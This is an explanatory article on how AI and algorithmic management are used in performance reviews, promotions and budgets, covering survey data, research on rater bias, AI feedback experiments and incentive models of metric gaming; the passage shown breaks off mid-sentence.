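# Using AI for managerial decisions: risks in performance reviews, personnel decisions and budgets

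## Which managerial decisions AI now makes or shapes

Managers decide who does which work, who gets a good rating, a raise or a warning, and how much money and staff each team has. In many firms, software now does part of this job. Researchers call this algorithmic management, which means using software, with or without AI, to do all or part of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks and evaluating or disciplining workers. Ride-hailing and delivery apps, whose drivers may never meet a supervisor, are familiar examples. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (2026), an editorial in a Scandinavian journal of occupational health, describes how the practice has spread rapidly from such platforms to logistics, retail and healthcare.

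Language models are a large part of why the use of AI in management later spread to offices. A language model is an AI system trained on text that can read documents and messages, write, and, when given tools, take actions. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Older management software could count hours or rank call times, but a language model can also write an explanation to an employee of why she missed a promotion, which makes it useful for managing jobs whose output is hard to count.

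### How reviews and budget rounds run

Performance reviews vary, but at a large employer each employee usually writes a self-assessment once or twice a year, and colleagues may add comments. The line manager combines these with any figures the firm keeps (sales, deadlines met, customer ratings) and his or her own recollections to write an assessment and give a rating. Many firms then hold a calibration meeting, where managers of neighbouring teams compare ratings and raise or lower some of them, so that "exceeds expectations" means roughly the same thing across teams. The ratings feed into raises, bonuses and promotions. Low ratings can lead to a performance improvement plan, a written list of targets that an employee has to meet to keep the job. Some employers are moving to shorter and more frequent conversations, which Sandle (2026), in *Q&A*, links to AI tools that relieve managers of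 paperwork.

Managers use their own judgment at nearly every step of a performance review. They choose which episodes to mention, how much to excuse a bad quarter, and whether to use their influence in the calibration meeting to support a borderline case.

A budget round starts months before the financial year. The finance department sends out a revenue forecast and guidance, for instance that headcount should stay flat. Each team head replies with a request and a justification for it. The request is usually last year's spending with some changes. Together, the requests nearly always exceed what the firm has. Finance staff and executives cut them, team heads argue back, and the executives or the board settle the total. The firm moves money again during the year as the forecasts turn out wrong. Most of the information in this process comes from the people who want the money, so executives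 learn whose numbers to discount.

Some of the information used in these decisions is recorded, often as a proxy measure, a quantity that stands in for what an employer wants. For example, an IT help desk counts closed tickets as a proxy for solved problems. CEC European Managers, a confederation of managers' associations, warns that quantitative indicators cannot always capture professional judgement, creativity or collaboration.

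Other knowledge is soft information, which is hard to record or verify. The head of a help desk may know that one technician closes few tickets because colleagues bring her the cases they cannot solve. A finance director may know that one department pads every budget request by a tenth and that another never does.

Managers also make informal agreements with their staff. For example, a manager asks an analyst to spend a year on a dull database migration and tells her she will be first in line for the next senior post. Economists call this kind of unwritten promise a relational contract. No court would enforce it, and it holds because both sides value the future relationship. Nobody enters it in the personnel system, so a program that ranks candidates from that system's records will rank her on a year with few recorded achievements.

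### Drafting, recommending and deciding

Managers can use AI for a review or a budget in quite different ways, and it helps to group these by what the human still contributes.

When AI drafts, the manager has already decided the substance and the software writes the text. A manager pastes rough notes into a chatbot and gets back a one-page review, or a team head gets a polished justification for two extra posts. The decision still takes soft information and promises into account, because the person who knows about them made it.

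When AI recommends, it produces a score, ranking or amount that a person can accept or change. It might propose a rating of three out of five and a raise of 2.5%, or a split of the training budget among six teams. The manager's private knowledge affects the decision only if the manager notices that the number is wrong and makes the effort to correct it.

When AI decides, the outcome takes effect without anyone approving the individual case. A delivery platform might suspend a courier whose customer rating falls below a threshold, or a purchasing system might freeze a team's spending when it reaches a limit. Information that nobody recorded in advance doesn't affect the result unless the affected person appeals and someone considers the appeal.

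The distinctions between drafting, recommending and deciding can blur. A chatbot that turns notes into a review also chooses the adjectives, which matter in a calibration meeting. If managers never change a recommended score, the AI is effectively making the decision. JPMorgan's limits on its own review-writing tool are one employer's attempt to maintain such a distinction.

Full automation seems unusual outside platform work. *Algorithmic Management*, an article from Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, draws on the sociologist Alex Wood's argument that most systems are "conditional", meaning they depend on input from human managers. Wood describes ride-hailing as a rare example of a highly automated system. A shop in San Francisco where an AI agent runs the business and manages the staff is also an exception.

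### What the OECD survey counted

*Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) provides the most careful count of how common these practices are. It is a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Between June and August 2024, interviewers telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers at firms with 20 or more employees in six countries and asked about 15 tools. Four of the tools instruct workers, for example by allocating schedules. Seven monitor workers, for example by tracking their work speed, location or tone on phone calls. The other four evaluate workers by setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance or maintaining a leaderboard.

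| Share of firms with at least one tool | Any type | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These numbers are high in good part because the definition is broad, as the OECD acknowledges in its summary of the survey. It covers software without AI, and even software that only collects data about workers. An electronic time clock would seem to qualify. So the American figure does not mean that AI rates staff in nine out of ten firms.

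The gap in the last column is more interesting because evaluation tools come closest to the decisions that change someone's pay or job. In Europe, their use ranges from 27% of firms in Italy to 40% in France. Across all six countries, 14% of firms have a tool for sanctioning poor performance, while 23% have one for rewarding good performance. Intrusive monitoring is also much more common in American firms. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a summary by the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, reports that 55% of firms in the United States monitor workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan.

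It is unclear why evaluation tools are common only in the United States. The OECD lists regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and social dialogue (talks between employers and workers' representatives) as possible reasons for low adoption, but does not go further. Firms that had adopted no tools of any kind gave cost as their main reason in every country. The second reason was staff resistance in Europe and Japan, and a lack of skills in the United States. That fits the idea that European and Japanese workers resist more. But few American firms are in this group, and the group's answers cannot explain why a German firm would buy scheduling software but not software that scores people.

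The American figures warrant some caution. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that 76% of US managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often had three to five and Japanese firms most often had one. It is a little odd for nearly every firm in a country to have either none of the tools or most of them, and some respondents may simply have said yes to every tool. Workers' answers suggest more moderate use. Tech Policy Press' *We need better data on workplace AI* cites a survey by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez of Columbia University, in which more than two-thirds of US workers reported some form of digital monitoring and nearly 40% reported that an algorithm assigned their tasks or schedules. Both surveys can be right, since a firm may own a tool and apply it to only a few of its staff. The workers' answers are probably the better guide to how many people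 feel the effects.

About 60% of the managers surveyed by the OECD also said that the tools had improved the quality of their decisions, which they credited to more information, speed and autonomy. This was their own assessment, and nobody compared the decisions with what later happened. US managers commonly thought that the tools made decisions less biased, while managers in Europe and Japan more often saw no effect or a net increase in bias.

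Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one worry about them. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong, followed by difficulty understanding the software's logic and poor protection of workers' health, at 27% each. Accountability easily becomes unclear when a tool makes recommendations. If a program proposes a low rating and a manager accepts it, the manager can blame the program, and an employee who wants to complain may struggle to tell whether the manager, the personnel department that bought the program or the vendor is responsible.

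### Managers with chatbots

The OECD's interviewers asked which tools firms provide. Many managers have since started using general-purpose chatbots, sometimes on their own initiative. The press most often quotes figures on this from Resume Builder, a website that sells help with writing CVs and has a commercial interest in publishing startling numbers about careers. Its survey is still worth a close look, if only because so many accounts misreport it.

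Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports a June 2025 survey of 1,342 full-time US managers, conducted by the online polling platform Pollfish. All had direct reports, some higher education, a household income of at least $75,000 and an employer with more than 11 staff. About 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those, or 61% of the sample, used it for decisions about their direct reports. Of this group, 78% used AI to determine raises, 77% promotions, 66% layoffs and 64% terminations.

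Fortune's *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire* (2025) reported the figures as shares of managers who use AI on their staff. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Who Deserves This Promotion?* instead gave the 78% as a share "of those surveyed". As shares of all 1,342 managers, the figures are about 48% for raises and 39% for terminations. Resume Builder's own headlines also overstate its data. According to one, a quarter of managers have replaced direct reports with AI. Of the managers who use AI on their staff, 46% had been told to look into replacing a position, and at most 43% of those replaced it. That is at most about a fifth of the managers who use AI on their staff and an eighth of the whole sample.

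A larger difficulty is that managers who said they "use AI to determine raises" could have meant different things. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* points out that they could have been organising data for a review or asking ChatGPT whom to lay off next. The survey does not separate the first use, which is close to drafting, from the second, which is a request for a recommendation. It is more informative about decisions made without human input. Of the managers who use AI to manage their staff, 5% said they let it make such decisions all the time and another 16% said often, which together is around 13% of everyone surveyed. Nearly all said they would step in if they disagreed with it. Law and the Workplace's *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), a commentary by employment lawyers, is openly sceptical of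 the results but concludes from them that the practice may be more extensive than employers realise.

That seems plausible given the tools involved. Among managers who use AI, 53% named ChatGPT as their main tool, 29% Microsoft's Copilot and 16% Google's Gemini. A manager can open a chatbot without the personnel department knowing, and the chatbot may have little information about an employee beyond what the manager types in. Only 32% of those using AI to manage people had received formal training in doing so ethically.

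TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reported in October 2026 that 33% of 1,000 managers surveyed by Headway had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, and that 31% had used it to resolve team conflicts. A similar survey a year earlier found that 41% used it to draft or revise reviews, but the two surveys worded their questions differently, so this is weak evidence of a decline.

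### The European figure of 42%

In late 2026 another number began to circulate, that 42% of EU employers use AI for staffing decisions, but the 42% are firms that use AI or algorithmic management for any purpose. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, an essay by the labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), describes the figure correctly in its body. The line under its title, however, states that nearly half of the employers surveyed distrust AI for staffing decisions, "yet 42 per cent already use it".

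The source is a Flash Eurobarometer, an opinion survey for the European Commission, published on 14 October 2026. It covered small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies, but not the largest employers. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that, among firms that already use such tools, 47% use them for customer service, 36% to monitor performance and productivity, and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. So about 15% of all the firms surveyed use them to monitor performance, which is still some way from using them to decide whom to promote.

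People take the decisions at 90% of companies, and 2% of decisions are fully automated, according to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026). About 49% of companies do not trust AI or automated systems in workforce matters. By contrast, 71% of Resume Builder's managers were confident that AI could make fair and unbiased decisions about employees. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Resume Builder asked only managers who had already chosen to use AI on their staff.

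These counts hardly cover budgets. None of the OECD's 15 tools allocates money between teams, and the Eurobarometer's definition of algorithmic management covers tasks, schedules, performance and staffing, but not budgets. Resume Builder's figure for raises comes closest, since a manager who sets raises is often dividing a fixed sum. There is no reliable count yet of how many firms let AI propose a whole department's budget for the next year.

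## The case for automation: human evaluators are inconsistent and partial

People who want AI to take on more of these decisions argue that managers judge employees badly, and that AI should be compared with the managers a firm actually has rather than with an ideal one. A manager with twelve direct reports may not know everyone's work, may remember only the last six weeks clearly, and may favour a friend on the team. Supporters of AI rarely claim that it judges employees perfectly, but a system that misses some context could still be an improvement on that manager.

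The evidence that managers judge badly is much stronger than the evidence that AI judges well. Psychologists have measured the flaws in human ratings for decades, but field tests of AI evaluation are few and mostly cover simple jobs.

### How much of a rating reflects the rater

Suppose a firm rates its staff from one to five. The variance of the ratings measures how widely they spread around the average, and researchers try to divide it up by cause. Some of it comes from real differences in performance. Some comes from the habits of individual raters, such as leniency (rating employees higher than their performance warrants) or letting one good impression colour everything else. The rater's position matters too, since a boss and a subordinate see different sides of a person, and the rest is chance, such as the rater's mood that day. If these causes are independent of each other, their contributions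 simply add up:

variance of ratings = performance + rater's habits + rater's position + chance

Separating a person's performance from a rater's habits takes several raters per person. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, studied two samples of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three dimensions of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. In a design like this, agreement among the raters counts as evidence of performance. If one boss gives a manager high marks on all three dimensions and nobody else does, the difference is attributed to that boss's habits.

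In both samples, a manager's rating depended more on who gave it than on how well the manager worked. Raters' habits accounted for 62% of the variance in ratings in the first sample and 53% in the second, while the manager's performance accounted for 21% and 25%. Chance accounted for 11% and 18%, and the rater's position made little difference.

These ratings were for the managers' development, not for pay, but ratings with consequences are probably no better. *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2023) combined 22 samples in which two direct supervisors rated the same employee. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.67 when researchers had collected them for a study and 0.60 when the firm used them to make decisions. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.60 means that replacing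 every employee's supervisor with an equally well-placed one would reverse the order of two randomly chosen employees about three times in ten. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), which covers 132 samples, puts the overall correlation at 0.65. The correlation was lower for managerial jobs, whose output is harder to count, than for other jobs (0.57 versus 0.68).

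Both figures are higher than the 0.52 that researchers relied on for many years, and there is a more basic reason not to treat all the disagreement as error. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues also found that differences between raters made up more than 49% of the variance in supervisors' ratings. But they point out that one supervisor may know an employee from client meetings and another from logistics, and the employee may be better at one than the other. They cite work on occupations where two raters watch the same person at the same time in the same setting, which raises agreement to roughly 0.8. That suggests a fair amount of the usual disagreement comes from seeing different work. Nobody knows how much, and Jackson and colleagues had to use an estimate from research on assessment centres, where trained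 observers score candidates in standard exercises.

Some of what looks like a rater's habit is soft information, so an automated system that removes all the differences between raters removes that knowledge along with the prejudice. A firm can also reduce the noise without AI, by asking a second supervisor for a rating. By the standard formula for averaging, two ratings that correlate at 0.60 have a combined reliability of 0.75. This isn't always possible, though, because many employees have only one boss who knows their work.

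### Ratings of potential, and who gets promoted

Managers' ratings can be systematically biased as well as randomly unfair. The best-known recent evidence comes from a large North American retail chain, where supervisors place each subordinate on a Nine Box grid, a three-by-three table of current performance against future potential. Performance ratings are based on past results, such as sales against targets, but potential ratings are forecasts and so depend more on the supervisor's subjective judgment.

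Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 29,809 of the chain's management-track employees. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance rating and 28% less likely to get the top rating for potential. According to the *Supplemental Appendix for "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025), the chain promoted 12.6% of the men and 11.0% of the women per year. Women's lower potential ratings account for 0.9 percentage points of this 1.6-point gap. Their higher performance ratings narrowed the gap by only about 0.2 points.

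Women's later performance suggests that supervisors underestimated their potential. Among men and women with the same performance and potential ratings, the women received higher performance ratings at the next evaluation and were less likely to leave the firm, yet their potential ratings stayed low. The later performance ratings are also managers' opinions, but among the 1,062 workers with sales figures, women sold more relative to their targets. The evidence is weaker for the further claim that women who were only just promoted outperform their male counterparts, because the estimates in the appendix are imprecise.

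Stereotypes are one likely reason for the gap. The summary of *Data and Code for "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) gives a second, "strategic retention". Supervisors gave higher potential ratings to people they expected to quit, who were more often men. This accounts for about an eighth of the gap in potential ratings. Supervisors also rated potential higher in units where a promoted employee usually stays under the same boss, and the gap between men and women tended to be smaller there. Some supervisors seem to have marked down people they did not want to lose. A program that scores candidates has no team of its own to protect, which is an argument for automation.

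But replacing managers' opinions with records of past results could lead to worse promotion decisions. Benson and colleagues used the same data to calculate what would happen if the chain ignored potential ratings altogether. The gender gap in promotions would nearly disappear, but the people promoted would perform worse on average. The ratings were biased but also informative, because a good department manager does not always make a good store manager, and supervisors could partly tell who would. In their calculation, raising the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings closed the gap and improved the predicted performance of those promoted. Benson and colleagues note, however, that supervisors might respond by marking women down in advance.

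Results from other firms are mixed. *Promotion decisions and the adoption of explicit potential assessment* describes a firm where promoted employees performed worse after it introduced ratings of potential, because supervisors did not differentiate enough between candidates. *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions* (Kordsmeyer, Godehardt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,199 employees of a wholesaler that operates in over 30 European and Asian countries. Men averaged 1.65 and women 1.50 on a three-point scale of potential, and the firm promoted 4.4% of men and 3.8% of women within the following year. Kordsmeyer and colleagues call these differences small to negligible, but women were about 14% less likely to be promoted, much the same as at the retailer.

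The explanation differs, however. The gap in potential ratings at the wholesaler was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for differences between its 43 subsidiaries, and women there did not have better performance ratings than men. There is therefore less evidence that supervisors there undervalued women. The retailer's bias is well documented, but other firms may not have it to the same degree.

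### AI feedback in a call centre

None of this work tested an AI system. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports the most useful field experiment that did. A large financial company in Asia employed people to phone borrowers who were behind on small loans. Experienced managers in its quality control department listened to some of the calls and emailed each employee a list of mistakes and better wordings. The company wanted to know whether an AI system could do this instead.

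It randomly divided 265 new employees on probation into four groups. Two groups got feedback from the AI and two from managers. Within each pair, the company told one group that the feedback came from AI and the other that it came from a manager, whether or not this was true. Everyone made 100 calls a day for a month to randomly assigned borrowers, and the AI and the managers each reviewed five calls per employee per day. The table gives the average amount each employee collected per day, in local currency. The month before, the average was 9,540 (about $1,360).

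| Who wrote the feedback | Employees believed it was AI | Employees believed it was a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Managers | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Employees with AI feedback collected 12.9% more than those with feedback from managers. The AI listed about 24 mistakes per email, compared with the managers' 11, and made more suggestions for each mistake. But employees who believed their feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager. In a survey afterwards, they also trusted the feedback less and worried more that AI would replace them.

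An employer that is honest with its staff can only choose between the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table. The gain between those two is 6.9%, about half of what the company could get by passing off the AI's feedback as a manager's. That is still substantial for one month, especially as the AI could have reviewed far more than five calls a day.

The findings may carry over only partly to performance reviews. Tong and colleagues limit their argument to jobs with well-structured tasks, and the phone calls they studied were close to ideal because the work was fully recorded and had a clear result in money. The managers only coached employees and had no say over promotion or dismissal, so the experiment did not test whether the AI could pick out the best employees. Tong and colleagues also suggest using AI feedback for veterans and human feedback for novices, since the loss from disclosure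 shrank with time in the firm. But the longest-serving employee in the experiment had been there for seven months, so the experiment offers little support for advice about veterans. The data are also unusually regular for field data. In the main analysis, an employee's earlier collections, the source of the feedback and a few background variables explain 96% of the variation, so a replication at another company would be welcome.

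Later work suggests that reactions to an AI evaluator vary with the task and the person. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment with a real work task. People who knew that an AI would judge them produced more, but the quality was lower for a given quantity. They were also more likely to use outside tools such as language models, though this does not appear to explain the difference. Reworked, a trade publication, describes research in which employees from underrepresented minorities worked harder after a negative evaluation from AI than after one from a human manager, while white men did the opposite. People who expect prejudice from managers may have good reason to prefer an AI evaluator.

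### Newer language models as evaluators

The call-centre system predates ChatGPT, but Rainer Michael Rilke and Dirk Sliwka provide a more recent comparison in a 2026 discussion paper on how language models rate performance. When the models had no clear objective standard and rated people one at a time, they repeated the familiar patterns of human raters. IZA@LISER Network's *AI as the evaluator* (2026) describes this as the human habit of being "too nice". The models spread their ratings more, and more accurately, when they rated several people at once.

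When the signals of performance were objective but noisy, the models were substantially more accurate than humans because they were less swayed by concern for the person they were rating and made fewer mistakes in weighing the evidence. They came close to Bayesian reasoning, the standard rule for how far a piece of evidence should shift a prior belief. Under that rule, one excellent month should raise a manager's opinion of a salesperson only a little if monthly sales vary a lot.

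So language models do best where good numbers exist, and lose much of their advantage where they don't, which is where employers would most like help. A firm with reliable output data for each employee may not need a language model to interpret it, since a spreadsheet could do much of the job. Still, firms have plenty of noisy numbers that managers misread, and employers could try applying the finding about rating several people at once.

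No field experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown AI choosing whom to promote or dismiss better than managers do. The closest evidence comes from hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes a randomised study by Jabarian and Henkel that followed applicants through to retention and productivity. The AI conducted the interviews by voice, but human recruiters still evaluated the applicants and decided whom to hire. The review concludes that field studies of this kind do not establish that language models' assessments are valid, or that less human discretion is always better. *From Text to Insight* (2026) compares several language models with human raters on 744 pieces of knowledge work, using the consensus of outside experts as the benchmark. This is a sensible test of how well a model judges documents, but much of what managers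 have to judge is not written down.

### One rule for everyone

Supporters of AI can argue that it is fairer, even without proof that it is more accurate, because it applies the same standard to every employee. Tussyadiah (2026), in *Should managers use AI to judge employees?*, thinks that humans must stay responsible for promotions and dismissals but accepts that AI can improve consistency and reduce some forms of human bias. Ratings depend so much on the rater that removing the luck of which boss an employee has would be very valuable.

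One objection is that a consistent rule repeats its errors everywhere it is used. If a scoring system undervalues people who have just returned from parental leave, it will do so at every site, every year, and employees cannot escape by changing teams. Individual managers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out for an employee who has several bosses over a career. Supporters of automation can answer that a repeated error is easier to find. A manager with eight reports may see someone return from leave only once every few years, too rarely to reveal a pattern, whereas a firm with one rule can compare hundreds of cases and correct the rule once. This seems right for large firms, provided someone there makes the comparison.

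The consistency argument also applies only to firms that have one rule. Two managers with the same chatbot can still apply different standards, because each writes their own prompt and notes. IMD's *AI for HR* (2026) warns that biased or incomplete information could make an AI-drafted review unfair. A lenient manager's notes will tend to produce a better-written but still lenient review. Consistency also weakens if managers can depart from the system's rating. In an experiment described in UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, the old bias returned when they could.

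Bias can enter earlier, through the data a system learns from. If the retail chain trained a model on its personnel records to predict supervisors' ratings of employees' potential, an accurate model would give women lower scores because supervisors did. Deleting the gender column might not help, because job titles, departments and working hours can reveal much of the same information. Training the model on later performance would be better, but the firm can see how people perform as store managers only if it promoted them, and supervisors chose whom to promote.

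The call-centre system had also learned from managers' feedback, yet it gave better feedback than the managers did. This may be because its training data pooled the work of many managers at similar firms. Pooling dilutes the quirks of any single rater, such as a dislike of chatty phone manners, but not a prejudice that most raters share. The individual habits that Scullen and colleagues measured are therefore a stronger argument for automation than the gender bias at the retailer, unless the employer deliberately corrects for that bias.

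### Audits and lobbying

Another argument is that employers can audit software in ways that they cannot audit a person. They can run the same self-assessment through a model twice, signed once by a man and once by a woman, and compare the ratings, whereas a manager would notice the repetition. *BiasLab* (2026) is one attempt to standardise such testing. It presents language models with claims on six workplace topics, in opposite framings and several languages, and measures which side they favour. The models often rejected a claim they disfavoured more strongly than they endorsed its opposite, which a single framing would not have revealed. Employers can run the test on several models before choosing one.

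Software lets an auditor repeat a single case with one fact changed, which is a real but limited advantage over human evaluators. A model's opinions about workplace topics may not predict how it rates a particular accountant, so employers would also have to test the model on their own reviews. An audit finds only the biases that somebody thought to test for, and a vendor's update can make last year's results obsolete. Human decisions can also be audited. Benson and colleagues audited tens of thousands of them using the retailer's ordinary records.

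According to an article from the American Association for Physician Leadership, AI should make human judgments easier to check. A reviewer would cite the memo in which someone caught a flawed assumption, rather than write that the person "demonstrates strategic leadership". AI makes this practical because it can search through a year of documents. A promotion committee could then read the memo and disagree with the reviewer. Someone still has to check that the search was fair to people who persuade others in conversation rather than in writing.

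Supporters also expect automation to reduce the reward for lobbying, which economists call influence activity. Employees cannot build a personal relationship with a scoring system, so those who are bad at promoting themselves would be at less of a disadvantage. The retailer's potential ratings illustrate what employees could gain, since those whom supervisors thought likely to quit got higher ratings and, with them, better chances of promotion. But a firm can have good reasons to respond when a valued employee threatens to leave. If the software ignores the threat, the firm may lose that person, and if a manager can make a counter-offer, employees again have a reason to lobby the manager.

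## The case against scoring by metrics: useful work that no measure records

A consistent scoring system can still do harm, because employees learn what raises the score and change how they work. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and have concluded that measuring only part of a job, even accurately, can be worse than not measuring it.

Puranam (2025), in *Is Your Boss Actually an Algorithm?*, gives the example of a software product manager. An algorithm can count the features she ships, the documents she writes and the meetings she attends. It doesn't record the difficult client she handled tactfully, the junior colleague she mentored or the old faults in the code that she kept from causing trouble. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, adds informal leadership and creative work to the list. Neither piece presents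 data, so neither shows how large the unrecorded share of a typical job is. Puranam concedes that humans are increasingly unlikely to beat an algorithm at finding patterns in the same data, but he objects that the algorithm doesn't have the same data as a human manager.

Missing some work matters more when some people do more of it than others, or when people stop doing it because the score has consequences. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure tends to lose its link with what it measured once people or systems aim at it. A help desk's ticket count may track solved problems quite well until bonuses depend on it. Technicians then have a reason to split one problem into three tickets and leave hard problems for someone else.

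### When tasks compete for the same hours

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employees get a fixed wage, even where the firm has good measures of their output. Simpler economic models implied that firms should tie pay much more closely to results. Holmstrom and Milgrom answered that a reward affects which parts of a job people work on, as well as how hard they work.

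One example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover.

In the model, a teacher adds effort to each task until the extra strain would outweigh the extra benefit to her. Effort on basic skills leaves her with less time and energy for everything else. If the school pays more for test results, she puts more effort into basic skills, and creative thinking becomes harder for her to teach. Because the school can't measure creative thinking, and so can't pay for it, its only remedy is to pay less for test results.

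Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best reward. If we ignore random noise in the measure, and assume that the teacher does some of the unmeasured work without being paid extra for it, the formula comes to this:

best reward = value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × amount of it displaced)

Suppose an extra hour of ticket work is worth $50 to a firm but takes half an hour of a technician's time away from helping colleagues, which is worth $80 an hour. The best reward for that hour of ticket work is then $50 − $40 = $10. If it takes away a full hour, the result is −$30, and the firm should not reward ticket work at all. If the two kinds of work help each other, the firm should add to the $50 instead of subtracting from it. For example, a technician who writes a good guide for colleagues might close her own tickets faster.

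The paper's extreme case is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure delays but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder puts no effort into them. On a fixed price, the builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work and divide it as the owner asks, because people do not dislike all work. Any bonus for speed would shift all the builder's effort to speed, so the best bonus is zero. This result assumes that effort is perfectly interchangeable between tasks. Real builders would not abandon all care for a ten-dollar bonus, so the model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

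All of this applies even if a firm pays no bonuses. Promotions, good assignments and the threat of dismissal also motivate employees, so an employer that sends an automated score to the promotion committee strengthens the incentive to score well, whether it means to or not.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food franchising as a pattern that fits their theory. Chains such as McDonald's owned about 30% of their outlets at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the manager of a company-owned outlet typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. One explanation is that franchisees own the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason to protect it, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might run it down. But chains may also differ in which outlets they choose to keep, so this evidence is suggestive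 at best.

To remedy this, they propose putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A help desk could pay some technicians partly by tickets closed and give others a flat salary for difficult cases and training. This seems sensible where the work divides cleanly, but it is less useful for a software engineer who mentors people while reviewing their code.

The same logic applies to managers who divide money and staff between activities. According to *Misaligned Agents* (2026), strong incentives make a manager respond more to her private information but also lead her to put too many resources into whatever is well measured. Raising the reward for the poorly measured activity makes things worse, because it encourages gaming. The paper suggests that the choice of manager can reduce the distortion when changing the rewards cannot.

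### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much a poor measure can cost. An employee can serve customers (a1) or help colleagues (a2), and a unit of either is worth 1 to the firm. Her effort costs her half the sum of the squares, so each extra unit is more tiring than the last:

surplus = a1 + a2 − ½(a1² + a2²)

The surplus is highest when she does one unit of each. The work is then worth 2, the effort costs 1, and the surplus is 1.

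The firm cannot see her effort directly, so it pays her b times some measure. She adds effort to each activity until the cost of a little more equals the pay for it, which makes her effort on each activity b times its weight in the measure. If the measure counts only customer service, a1 = b and a2 = 0, and the surplus is b − ½b², which is highest at b = 1, where it is 0.5.

The model can also include a third activity, a3, which raises the measure but is worth nothing, such as opening needless tickets. It takes her effort in the same way. If a1 and a3 count equally toward the measure, she does b units of each, and the surplus falls to b − b².

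| What the measure counts | b | a1 | a2 | a3 | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both useful activities | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Customer service only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Customer service and needless tickets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The same, with too strong a reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the worrying one. An employer that doesn't know about a3 would choose b = 1 and see measured output that is twice the technician's real customer service, but would gain nothing overall.

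*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) gives a general formula for these numbers. The numerator multiplies each activity's value by its weight in the measure, adds the products and squares the total. The denominator is the sum of the squared values times the sum of the squared weights. With needless tickets, the result is 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25, so the firm can get 25% of the ideal surplus.

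There are many real examples of people raising their scores without doing better work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. An employer that grades staff on how much they use AI would have a similar problem, since anyone can give a chatbot pointless tasks.

AI tools can also make needless activity, a3, easier. Suppose a language model cuts the effort needed for a given amount of it to a quarter. The best b then falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the surplus from 0.25 to 0.1. Even at the best b, four fifths of the employee's measured output is now needless activity. This is a reason to be careful with measures that count text, such as reports written or comments left on colleagues' work.

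The example makes metrics look better than they are in two ways. First, its activities don't compete for time. The employee neglects her colleagues because nobody pays her to help them, and a stronger reward for customer service doesn't make this worse. Second, she does nothing without a reward, so a fixed wage produces no surplus and even the bad measure does better. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the builder does useful work for a fixed price, which is why a bonus can destroy value.

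Whether scoring helps depends a good deal on what employees would do without it. A score based on code output could easily do more harm than good if an engineer is conscientious and already helps her colleagues, but a crude measure may be better than none for someone who does very little without supervision.

### Distorted counts and noisy managers

Employers who reject metrics usually have to rely on managers' opinions, which are unreliable in other ways. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, offers a way to compare the two by looking at a measure's distortion, meaning how far it pulls effort away from what the firm values, and its risk, meaning how much it varies for reasons outside the employee's control. An exact ticket count has little risk but may be badly distorted, while a manager's overall rating can cover the whole job but is noisy.

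In the example above, a rating that covers both useful activities but includes random noise yields a surplus of

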